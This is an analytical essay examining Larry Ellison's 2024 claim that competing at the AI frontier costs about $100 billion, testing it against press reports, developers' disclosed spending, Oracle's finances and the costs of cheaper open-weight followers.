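# Larry Ellison on the $100 billion price of entering the frontier AI race

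## What Ellison said in 2024

In September 2024 Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer, told financial analysts that anyone who wanted to compete at the most advanced level of artificial intelligence (AI) would have to spend around $100 billion. He said the race would never end, and that only a handful of companies and perhaps one country would take part. Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977. The company became known for database software, which large organisations use to store and search their records, and later began renting out computing capacity in its own data centres. Companies that develop AI became important customers of this cloud business.

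Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through an artificial neural network and adjusting the network until its output is good. Inference comes after training, and Oracle defines it as using the trained model to produce answers without retraining it. Both stages need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Because these chips use so much electricity, the industry measures its largest data centres by power. A gigawatt data centre draws about one billion watts, which Ellison compared to the power used by "a pretty good-sized city".

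### The three statements

Ellison made that comparison on Oracle's annual results call on 11 June 2024, after Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked why Oracle should keep winning AI customers for several more years. Ellison replied that Oracle was bringing a 200-megawatt data centre online, had already sold about half of it for a period, and was planning sites close to a gigawatt. Such sites would find customers because "this AI race is going to go on for a long time", according to AllMind's *Q4 2024 Oracle Corp Earnings Call*. Developers would have to keep their models current as well as get ahead, and that would take larger and larger data centres. CRN's *As Oracle Inks Partnerships With OpenAI, Google Cloud* carried the same remarks. Ellison had not yet said how much it would cost to enter the race or how many competitors it would have.

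He did both on the next earnings call, on 9 September. In his prepared remarks he said that Oracle had 162 data centres running or under construction, the largest of them an 800-megawatt site, and would soon start building beyond a gigawatt. Mark Murphy of JPMorgan then asked what would happen when the market moved from training to inference. Training takes a great deal of compute. If inference turned out to need less, the boom in training might prove to be a bubble. (In MarketBeat's *Oracle Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* the question and the answer carry the same speaker label, so a hasty reader can take Murphy's worry for Ellison's own.)

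Ellison said many people think of training a model as being like sending a child to college, where after four years the child goes to work and the paying stops. He disagreed, saying that "this race goes on forever to build a better and better neural network", at a cost that becomes "astronomical". He put "the entry price for a real frontier model" at around $100 billion over the next four or five years "for anyone who wants to play in that game". Because this was a lot of money and it would not get easier, he said, there would not be many such models. He declined to name the companies that could manage it, saying "this is not the place to list who can actually build one".

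Ellison made an exception for specialised models, giving no entry price for them, and he expected many more to be built. He was personally involved in projects that use AI to find cancer in biopsy slides, CAT scans and blood tests. A model for reading biopsy slides learns from millions of them and gains little from other training data. It does not necessarily build on the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

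Ellison ended his answer by predicting "an ongoing battle for technical supremacy" between "a handful of companies and maybe 1 nation state", lasting at least five years and probably closer to ten. He told Murphy this meant Oracle's business would keep growing, with "no slowdown or shift coming". He added that Oracle was designing a data centre of more than a gigawatt at a location with building permits for three small nuclear reactors.

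Three days later, on 12 September, Ellison took questions for more than an hour at Oracle's annual meeting for financial analysts. Oracle (2024) put the programme and recordings online. He asked the audience what it would cost to build a frontier model over the next three years and answered, "One hundred billion." Gerut (2024) reported in *Larry Ellison and Elon Musk ‘begged’ Nvidia’s Jensen Huang for more GPUs* that Ellison said this sum was "going to get you in the game" and that not many companies or countries would take part. He compared the contest to Formula One, where three drivers stand on the podium but there is "really kind of one winner".

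The two September versions do not quite agree. Spending $100 billion over four or five years means $20 billion to $25 billion a year, while spending it over three years means about $33 billion a year, a third to two thirds more. Ellison also changed the single nation state he mentioned on 9 September to an unspecified small number of countries. He gave no breakdown on the earnings call, and because the total stayed the same when the period shrank, it looks more like a round number meant to convey scale than a calculated cost.

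### What the press got wrong

Several outlets repeated the figure but changed its meaning. Tom's Hardware, in *Elon Musk and Larry Ellison begged Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, reported that frontier models of the next three years would cost $100 billion to train. Ellison's phrasing on 12 September suggests that reading, because he asked what it costs to build "a frontier model". His fuller statement on the earnings call rules it out. There he gave $100 billion as the price of competing for several years, during which companies keep training new models.

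Training costs also make it implausible that Ellison meant $100 billion for a single model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost of training a frontier model had grown by a factor of two to three a year for eight years, and that the largest models would pass $1 billion by 2027. If costs kept growing at that pace, a single model would take roughly another four to seven years to reach $100 billion, which would be in the 2030s.

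Asianfin's *Oracle Chairman Predicts $100 Billion Entry Barrier for Cutting-Edge AI Models* got the timing wrong, saying the entry barrier would rise to $100 billion "within the next decade". Ellison was using ten years to describe how long the contest would last. His $100 billion price applied immediately, to anyone who entered and kept going for the next few years. His forecast could therefore be checked from 2027, whereas Asianfin's version could not be proved wrong before 2034.

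TweakTown's *Oracle CEO says company is spending $100+ billion on 2000+ data centers* misreported the $100 billion entry price as Oracle's own spending. Its headline also wrongly called Ellison the chief executive, a post that Safra Catz held. Oracle planned capital expenditure of about $15 billion for that fiscal year, according to Quartr's *Oracle (ORCL) Financial Analyst Meeting 2024 summary* (2026).

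### The argument in steps

Ellison was answering questions aloud, and his reasoning is easier to test when its steps stand apart:

1. Competing at the frontier costs around $100 billion over three to five years.
2. The spending cannot stop, because a developer that stops improving its model falls behind.
3. Few companies, and perhaps one state, can pay on that scale for that long.
4. So few will compete, for at least five years and probably ten.

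The second premise matters more than its place in the list suggests. If the race had a finish line, the $100 billion would be a one-time cost, and a latecomer could save up for it or wait for better chips to lower it. Ellison said it "doesn't get easier," which rules out waiting, but he gave no evidence for this beyond the general rise in costs.

The third premise is the least supported. Ellison did not name anyone who could or could not pay, or say whether "few" reflected a lack of money or an unwillingness to risk it. The argument also assumes, though he never said so, that each competitor must pay the full price itself. If a follower can get close to the frontier cheaply by using the leaders' discoveries, the conclusion fails even if all three premises are true.

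The conclusion also concerns only the number of developers at the frontier of general-purpose AI. It does not cover specialised models, or how many people and firms can use a frontier model once it is built. Other writers go further and argue that having few developers would lead to a dangerous concentration of power. That argument needs two more premises, that control of a frontier model brings power over others and that neither competition among the few developers nor government action would check that power. Ellison supplied neither premise. On the September call he drew a commercial conclusion, that demand for data centres would hold up.

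### Earlier versions of the figure

Ellison gave no source for the $100 billion figure on the earnings call, but people in the industry had been using it for months to describe different things.

On 29 March 2024, *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* (Gardizy and Efrati, 2024), published by the technology news site The Information, reported that executives at the two companies were drawing up plans for a data centre project with millions of specialised chips. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024), the project could cost as much as $100 billion and would include a supercomputer, Stargate, that would start up in 2028. The $100 billion was the reported price of a single planned project.

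Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expected in August 2023 to see models costing more than $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025, according to Fortune (2024). In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which The Decoder summarised, he said current models cost around $100 million, those in training cost close to $1 billion, and those of 2025 and 2026 would cost $5 billion or $10 billion.

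The larger number appeared in June 2024 in a podcast from Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024). Amodei thought that spending on a model would reach "10 or a hundred billion" in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. Only the top of that range matches Ellison's figure. The podcast also includes an earlier version of Ellison's remark about a small field, the observation that "not many" could take part. The transcript doesn't separate the two speakers, but ITPro attributed the observation to the host, Nicolai Tangen. When Tangen pointed out that Anthropic did not have that kind of money, Amodei replied that it had raised a little over $8 billion to date. Tom's Hardware presented Ellison as echoing Amodei, which may be how a price for several years of competition came to be treated as the price of one model.

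The claim closest in substance to Ellison's comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. A cluster is a large group of chips wired together to train one model. Aschenbrenner started with the cluster behind OpenAI's GPT-4, which he dated to 2022, and assumed that the compute in the largest clusters would grow about tenfold every two years. He roughly estimated that the leading cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about one gigawatt in 2026, and would cost hundreds of billions and draw about ten gigawatts in 2028. Ellison's $100 billion falls between the two costs, and most of his timetable falls between the two dates.

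Aschenbrenner also explained why competing costs more than a training run. The usual figure of $100 million for GPT-4 is roughly the cost of renting the chips for the run, which took about three months. But nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for only three months, and a developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. He estimated the cost at around $500 million, counting about 25,000 chips at a dollar an hour each for two to three years. The same reasoning supports Ellison's choice to quote a multi-year price.

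These earlier figures make Ellison's seem less eccentric than it sounded on the call, but they only weakly corroborate it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner were extrapolating from a trend in spending, and Aschenbrenner cited the rumoured Microsoft and OpenAI project as a sign that the trend was continuing. No developer had yet spent that much.

### Ellison's interest as a seller

Ellison had strong commercial reasons to believe in an expensive, endless race, because Oracle sells what the competing companies need. Murphy was in effect asking whether that market might shrink, and the audience was people who advise investors on Oracle's shares. At the meeting where Ellison repeated the $100 billion figure, Oracle raised its revenue target for fiscal 2026 to more than $66 billion and projected more than $104 billion for fiscal 2029, according to Quartr. The shares rose 20% that month, according to Asianfin,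 and Ellison's fortune rose with them.

That is a good reason to check the claim against other evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false. It also explains some parts of the claim better than others. A high price and an endless race both suit a supplier. Having only a handful of companies in the race suits it less, because a supplier with few large customers suffers badly if one leaves or cannot pay.

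Ellison also had information that outsiders lacked. In June he told analysts that Oracle had signed AI contracts worth $12.5 billion with 30 customers in one quarter, and in AllMind's transcript he lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, xAI and OpenAI among the companies using its cloud. Catz said that by September Oracle's backlog, meaning contracted revenue not yet earned, was $99 billion across all its businesses, and that demand still exceeded supply. Ellison also knew the market as a buyer. He told the analysts that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to dinner and "begged" him for more GPUs.

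It is harder to say how far the orders support the $100 billion figure. The June contracts average a little over $400 million per customer, a tiny fraction of that amount. Some were surely much larger than the average, and the biggest developers also bought capacity elsewhere or built their own, so Ellison may have been drawing on plans that customers had described to him in private. But developers' agreement to buy capacity doesn't establish that they had to spend so much to compete, and the first premise depends on their having to.

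## What the $100 billion pays for

Reports on the cost of AI often confuse five amounts, and whether $100 billion looks too high or too low depends on which one Ellison meant. The first is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Research and development spending covers that run and the experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models behind it. Capital expenditure covers lasting assets such as data centres and chips, so a developer that rents its compute has little of it. A developer's total spending over several years includes research, staff and the cost of answering customers' requests. Commitments are contracts for future purchases, for which the developer may not have paid anything yet.

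The final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably cost a few hundred million dollars. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed commitments of about $900 billion, more than a thousand times as much.

### Which amount Ellison meant

Ellison's wording fits total spending best. He gave a price spread over several years, which rules out a final training run. Commitments also fit badly, because a company can sign a twenty-year lease and pay little of it in the first five years. Capital expenditure fits better, since Ellison had just described Oracle's data centres to the same analysts, but it leaves out rented compute. His price was for anyone entering the race, and several of the companies already in it rented their compute from Oracle and its rivals.

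It is less clear whether he was counting inference, because his answer to Murphy was mainly about training. The $100 billion may pay only for developing models, with the cost of serving customers on top, or it may cover everything the developer spends. Developers will reach $100 billion sooner if all their spending counts, which makes Ellison's claim easier to satisfy.

His two timetables also end at different times. The three-year one, at about $33 billion a year, ends in September 2027. The one from the earnings call, at $20 billion to $25 billion a year, ends between September 2028 and September 2029.

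### How much capacity the sum buys

In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank put the cost of Stargate, by then their joint data centre programme, at $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. That is $50 billion a gigawatt, which fits Aschenbrenner's estimate for a one-gigawatt cluster. At that rate, $100 billion would buy two gigawatts outright, not counting electricity and staff.

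$100 billion would rent a similar amount of capacity. The Wall Street Journal reported in the same month that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, assuming even payments and full capacity from the start. At that price, $100 billion rents 2.5 gigawatts for three years, 1.9 for four or 1.5 for five. Renting a gigawatt for four years costs slightly more than buying one. The buyer also has to run the site, but keeps the building and some ageing chips at the end.

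Chip rental prices give a figure of much the same scale. The research organisation Epoch AI cites a typical price of about $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick for AI compute. At that rate, $100 billion buys 50 billion chip-hours. Epoch AI also estimated, from OpenAI's own disclosure of its power capacity, that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by about the end of 2025. Renting that many for $100 billion would be possible for about three years and four months, roughly the period Ellison gave.

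### What developers have spent on models

Final training runs are a small part of the bill. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's cost about $40 million, counting only energy and the share of the chips' useful life the run took up. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour, all near the middle of those ranges, the run would have cost about $400 million. That would be a tenfold rise in roughly two years, faster than the two- to threefold annual growth Cottier and colleagues had measured, but part of the rise comes from using rental prices, which include the cloud company's profit.

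OpenAI's whole compute bill for 2024 was far larger. Epoch AI worked from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the last figure spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion and brings all research and development to $5 billion. (The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.)

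Only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute went on final training runs for released models. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their research compute when they listed their shares. Final runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12% at Z.ai and 10% at OpenAI. The estimates have wide margins of error, but all three companies spent most of the money on finding out what to train.

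If a developer split $100 billion the way OpenAI split its compute spending in 2024, about $7 billion would go to final training runs, $66 billion to other research and development, and $26 billion to inference.

The split between training and inference has changed less than total spending. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). This favours Ellison's view over Murphy's worry, because inference had not displaced training even at a company whose sales were growing very fast.

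Anthropic then spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's rate, close to $40 billion a year, was Anthropic's first to exceed the $33 billion a year in Ellison's highest version. In 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion on compute, well below the $20 billion a year in his lowest version. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

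### The five American developers

Anthropic's accounts provide the closest test of the $100 billion figure. The company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, on 26 October and amended it twice in November. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, and the revenue and loss for 2024 imply about $3.4 billion for that year. The revenue and operating losses in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) add up to costs of $34.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic therefore spent about $50 billion between January 2024 and September 2026, more than two thirds of it in the last nine months.

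Anthropic's amendment of 2 November put its commitments at $895.4 billion, and the amendment of 10 November raised them to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, whereas Ellison's $100 billion price covers several years.

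Anthropic may never pay some of this money. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights. But the total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

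OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, so its spending has to be estimated. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion in 2025. Adding the $6.8 billion from 2024 brings the two-year total to about $24 billion.

Google and Meta publish capital expenditure for the whole company, including spending on search, advertising, social networks and, at Google, data centres that it rents to others. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $144 billion for 2024 and 2025 together, and Meta reported about $111 billion. Epoch AI gives wide ranges for the compute of both companies' AI laboratories because outsiders don't know how the companies divide their compute. The fifth developer, xAI, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which uses some of its data centres and rents others to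 Anthropic.

| Developer | Money spent | Money committed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $24 billion on compute, 2024 and 2025 | About $50 billion on compute in 2026; about $300 billion to Oracle over roughly five years |
| Anthropic | About $50 billion on all costs, January 2024 to September 2026 | $900.9 billion up to 2045, including $70.7 billion due by September 2027 |
| Google | About $144 billion of capital expenditure, whole company, 2024 and 2025 | $175 billion to $185 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, as planned that February |
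| Meta | About $111 billion of capital expenditure, whole company, 2024 and 2025 | $115 billion to $135 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, as planned that January |
| xAI | No comparable total | No comparable total; SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 |

The rows measure different things, and adding them together would count some money twice. When OpenAI rents a data centre from Oracle, the cost of the chips appears in Oracle's capital expenditure and again, over several years, in OpenAI's running costs.

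Even so, the table largely rules out the idea that developers had to spend $100 billion before they reached the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic got there after spending less. Anthropic had spent about $16 billion over 2024 and 2025, by which time its models were competing with OpenAI's. xAI, founded in 2023, had a competitive model within about two years and had raised far less than $100 billion by then. Google spent more, but it had released Gemini in December 2023, before the spending in the table. Spending $100 billion was not sufficient either, since Meta's capital expenditure passed that amount and its models still trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's in 2025.

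The figure is much more accurate as the price of staying at the frontier. Anthropic's costs since January 2025 come to about $47 billion, and payments due by September 2027 would bring the total to about $118 billion, excluding staff pay for that last year. OpenAI's compute spending since September 2024 would pass $100 billion in the summer of 2027 even if it stayed at its 2026 pace. Both companies would then meet the three-year version on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, Anthropic would probably fall short in September 2027 and reach $100 billion during 2028, assuming it keeps spending around 70% of its compute budget on research and development.

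These projections show what the two companies plan to spend, which may be more than they need. Anthropic's prospectus supports Ellison on this point. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes its statement that developing frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Anthropic has a reason to call compute essential, since it is asking investors for money to buy it, but it is liable if the prospectus misleads them, and it had already signed contracts on the same assumption.

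The filing also weakens Ellison's suggestion that few companies can pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Customers had paid for most of its spending, and investors had covered only about $10 billion. An entrant therefore doesn't need $100 billion at the start if its early models sell well enough to pay for the later ones.

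That kind of funding can disappear quickly. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts, Dina reports. Anthropic also went back to investors, listing on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, with about $81 billion of shares in the base offering, the Associated Press reported. That is only a little more than one year of its contracted payments, and the prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

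### Renting instead of owning

Developers could reach the frontier for less than $100 billion partly because other companies had paid for the data centres. A cloud company secures the land and power, borrows money, buys the chips and charges the developer for using them. The developer needs less capital upfront and can start training sooner. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because a data centre costs money rather than making it.

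Who bears the loss if demand is lower than expected depends on the contract. Anthropic owes Google a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity, so Anthropic bears most of that risk. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel most of its agreements with Musk's company at 90 days' notice, which would leave that company with the chips. Flexible terms usually cost more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for compute on short-term terms, which it described as significantly more expensive than its long contracts, and it gave this as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss.

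Lenders and suppliers can carry the risk too. A separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts the company's debt at about $35 billion, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic's capital expenditure does not include this debt, although the chips are for its use.

Renting also means relying on competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute while selling their own AI products, and Anthropic warned investors that they could put their own needs first. Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated data centres from other partners, for $125.2 billion over five years, according to Forlini. These partners still find the sites and the power and run the buildings, so Anthropic gains control without paying to build.

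### Oracle pays first

Oracle's capital spending shows what the arrangement costs suppliers. When Ellison named his price, the company planned to spend about $15 billion on capital projects that fiscal year. In fiscal 2026, which ended in May 2026, it spent $55.7 billion, more than the $50 billion it had told investors to expect, according to Stan (2026) in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*. In one year, a single supplier spent more than half of Ellison's entry price on capacity for several developers.

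Oracle has to spend money on a data centre up front, but it can't record revenue from the contract until the centre is running. Tech Times' *Oracle AI Spending Surges* (2026) explains that this gap between spending and revenue widens as Oracle builds faster. Oracle's backlog had grown from $99 billion in September 2024 to $638 billion, about seven times the revenue it expected for fiscal 2027. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was minus $23.7 billion for the year.

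Oracle borrowed to cover the difference. According to *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (Wheatley, 2026), it had already raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in new shares, and it planned to raise another $40 billion. Its shares fell 9% in late trading on the day it announced this, although revenue and profit had beaten forecasts and cloud infrastructure sales had risen 93%.

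Investors had reason to worry about OpenAI in particular. Its $300 billion contract made up nearly half of Oracle's backlog, if it remained there in full. Spread evenly over five years, the contract comes to $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI had committed to spend on compute from all its suppliers in 2026. OpenAI can honour it only if its spending keeps growing, so Oracle's ability to repay its lenders now depends on Ellison being right that the race won't slow down.

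Oracle has shifted part of the cost to its customers. Some pay in advance, and others supply their own chips and need Oracle to provide only the building, the power and the network. The following quarter, Oracle's revenue rose 30% while it held down capital expenditure. The Information's *Oracle Keeps a Lid on Capex as Customers Pay Up-Front* attributes the limited spending to the advance payments. Customers who pay in advance need more of the money at the start, which makes the entry price harder to meet for a developer without large reserves.

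## Whether the race ends and whether followers can pay less

How long developers keep buying capacity depends on whether their race has an end. When two companies compete for a patent, one wins it and the other stops spending because there is nothing left to win. The race for the best AI model has no such end, because the leading developer can charge more while it leads, but rivals catch up and it has to spend again to stay ahead.

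Ellison meant that the race has no end, as his remark about college fees shows. He also said the battle would last at least five years and probably ten, but this was probably how far ahead he was willing to forecast, since in Oracle's *ORCL Q1 2025 Earnings Call* he introduces five and ten years as horizons an investor might have.

His Formula One comparison fits less well, because a grand prix ends and has one winner. A whole season is a better comparison, since the teams keep redesigning their cars and the winner of one race gets no head start in the next. But Gerut also reports him saying that being first to build the most capable neural network "is a big deal", which suggests a lasting prize. Ellison never explained what that prize would be. If the best model helped its developer build the next one faster than anyone else could, the developer's lead would grow. The race would then be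 over in practice, and the losers would have little reason to keep renting data centres from Oracle.

So far, leads have shrunk. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts releases from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new high in June 2026. By 4 November, the Chinese developer Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run or adapt the model. Anthropic's lead over open-weight models would have lasted about five months if it had stopped at Fable 5, but it had released Fable 5.1 by September, and Fable 5.2 led the index in December.

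### Why catching up costs less

The cost of training a frontier model keeps rising, but the cost of matching an existing model's performance falls, partly because developers find better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar also improves by roughly 30% a year. Together, these two trends cut the cost by a factor of about 3.7 a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $27 million to match a year later and $7 million after two years.

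Followers save on research as well, since a follower that reads which design worked can skip many of the experiments that failed.

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a leading model large numbers of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation can shorten a follower's lag, but somebody has to pay for the leading model first, and a developer can prevent others from distilling its best model by not releasing it.

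### What DeepSeek and other followers spent

DeepSeek became the best-known example of a cheap follower when it released its open-weight model V3 in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
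| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training to improve its answers | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data, according to DeepSeek's report, though many people took it for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price, so it also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users. The company trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s rather than on rented chips, and at $30,000 each the chips would have cost around $60 million.

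DeepSeek had many more chips than that. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, with servers worth about $1.6 billion and operating costs of another $944 million. SemiAnalysis made this estimate from outside the company, and the hedge fund used some of the chips for trading. Even so, the total of about $2.5 billion is a better comparison with Ellison's $100 billion entry price than $5.6 million is, and it is only a fortieth of his figure.

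The trend in algorithms and chips also makes V3's low training cost less surprising. On that trend, matching GPT-4, which cost $100 million to train, would have cost about $7 million two years later. V3 was somewhat better than GPT-4 and cost somewhat less than that. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives V3 an average of 94.1 across four benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-4o an average of 95.5. But GPT-4o was seven months old by the time V3 came out, and OpenAI had already moved past it with o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering.

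Moonshot's costs are harder to establish. In November 2025 CNBC reported, from an unnamed source, that Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's staff replied that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it. Its later models are much larger. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026), about four times as many as V3. Training compute depends more on how many parameters the model uses at each step than on the total, so the cost may not have quadrupled, but followers' costs are evidently rising too.

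The most reliable figures come from Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, and MiniMax, because auditors checked the accounts in their Hong Kong listing documents. MiniMax spent about $450 million on research and development from the start of 2022 to September 2025. Zhipu spent about 4.4 billion yuan (a little over $600 million) from 2022 to June 2025. These sums include salaries and failed experiments as well as training. OpenAI's research compute for 2024 alone cost nearly five times as much as the two companies' combined research and development over more than three years.

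### How far behind the followers are

Low spending is evidence against Ellison's claim only if it keeps a developer near the frontier. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The lag grew by a day every day after publication, so the result depends on when in the release cycle someone measures it.

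Estimates of the average lag vary less. Epoch AI puts it at four months since January 2026 on its capability index, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months using data from METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. A customer might not notice the difference on shorter tasks.

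These figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests deserve more weight. The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. All these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

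Open weights are also a poor sign that a model was cheap to make. Amazon spends far more on data centres than Moonshot could, but its open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind the frontier, further behind than Moonshot.

A lag of four months is too short for better algorithms and chips to explain the gap in spending. At the rates above, these improvements would cut the cost of matching a model by only about 35% in four months, whereas MiniMax's 2024 research budget was less than 4% of OpenAI's spending on research compute. Much of the rest presumably comes from published methods, distillation, lower pay, a narrower range of products, and benchmarks that make the followers look closer than they are. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes, which matters for future followers because leaders can restrict distillation and stop publishing methods but can't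 prevent chips from getting cheaper.

### Whether cheap followers refute Ellison

Whether Ellison was right about the entry price depends on how strictly "frontier" is defined. If it includes models three or four months behind the best, he was wrong, because Moonshot has made one for far less than $100 billion. If it includes only the best models, none of the Chinese developers has tested his claim.

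Ellison's language mostly supports the strict reading. He spoke of a "real frontier model", a battle for supremacy and one winner. But on the same call he listed Meta's Llama alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, even though the largest Llama model had been 71 days behind when Meta released it that July. On balance, the followers limit his claim to the leading edge. That is a substantial limit, because many customers don't need the leading edge, and a prediction that few companies will lead is much weaker than a prediction that few will have capable models.

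Followers that spend less also make the race harder to leave, because a leader that stops improving soon faces rivals offering the same quality for less. If open-weight models lag by about four months, Anthropic has roughly that long to earn a premium from each advance before they can match it. At its third-quarter rate, it was spending about $13 billion on compute every four months.

Leaders can afford this as long as customers keep finding uses for the extra capability. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that they do. Its author still pays for the most capable model, and expects the best closed models to keep making more valuable tasks possible while prices collapse for tasks that open models have learned. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the same newsletter, predicts that open models will take over more repetitive work and treats their future as a question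 of economics more than ability. If the new tasks stopped being worth much more than the old ones, leaders would lose the income that pays for the next model, and Ellison's endless race would end without a winner.

### What Ellison has said since

After his answer to Murphy, Ellison shifted his emphasis from building models to using them. On the September 2025 earnings call he said the inference market was "much larger than the training market", according to CRN Asia's *Oracle Q1 earnings*. He explained that the money going into training would eventually have to become products that people buy, and those products run on inference. This is consistent with his earlier answer, since both markets can grow at once, but it means the training race can continue only if inference brings in income.

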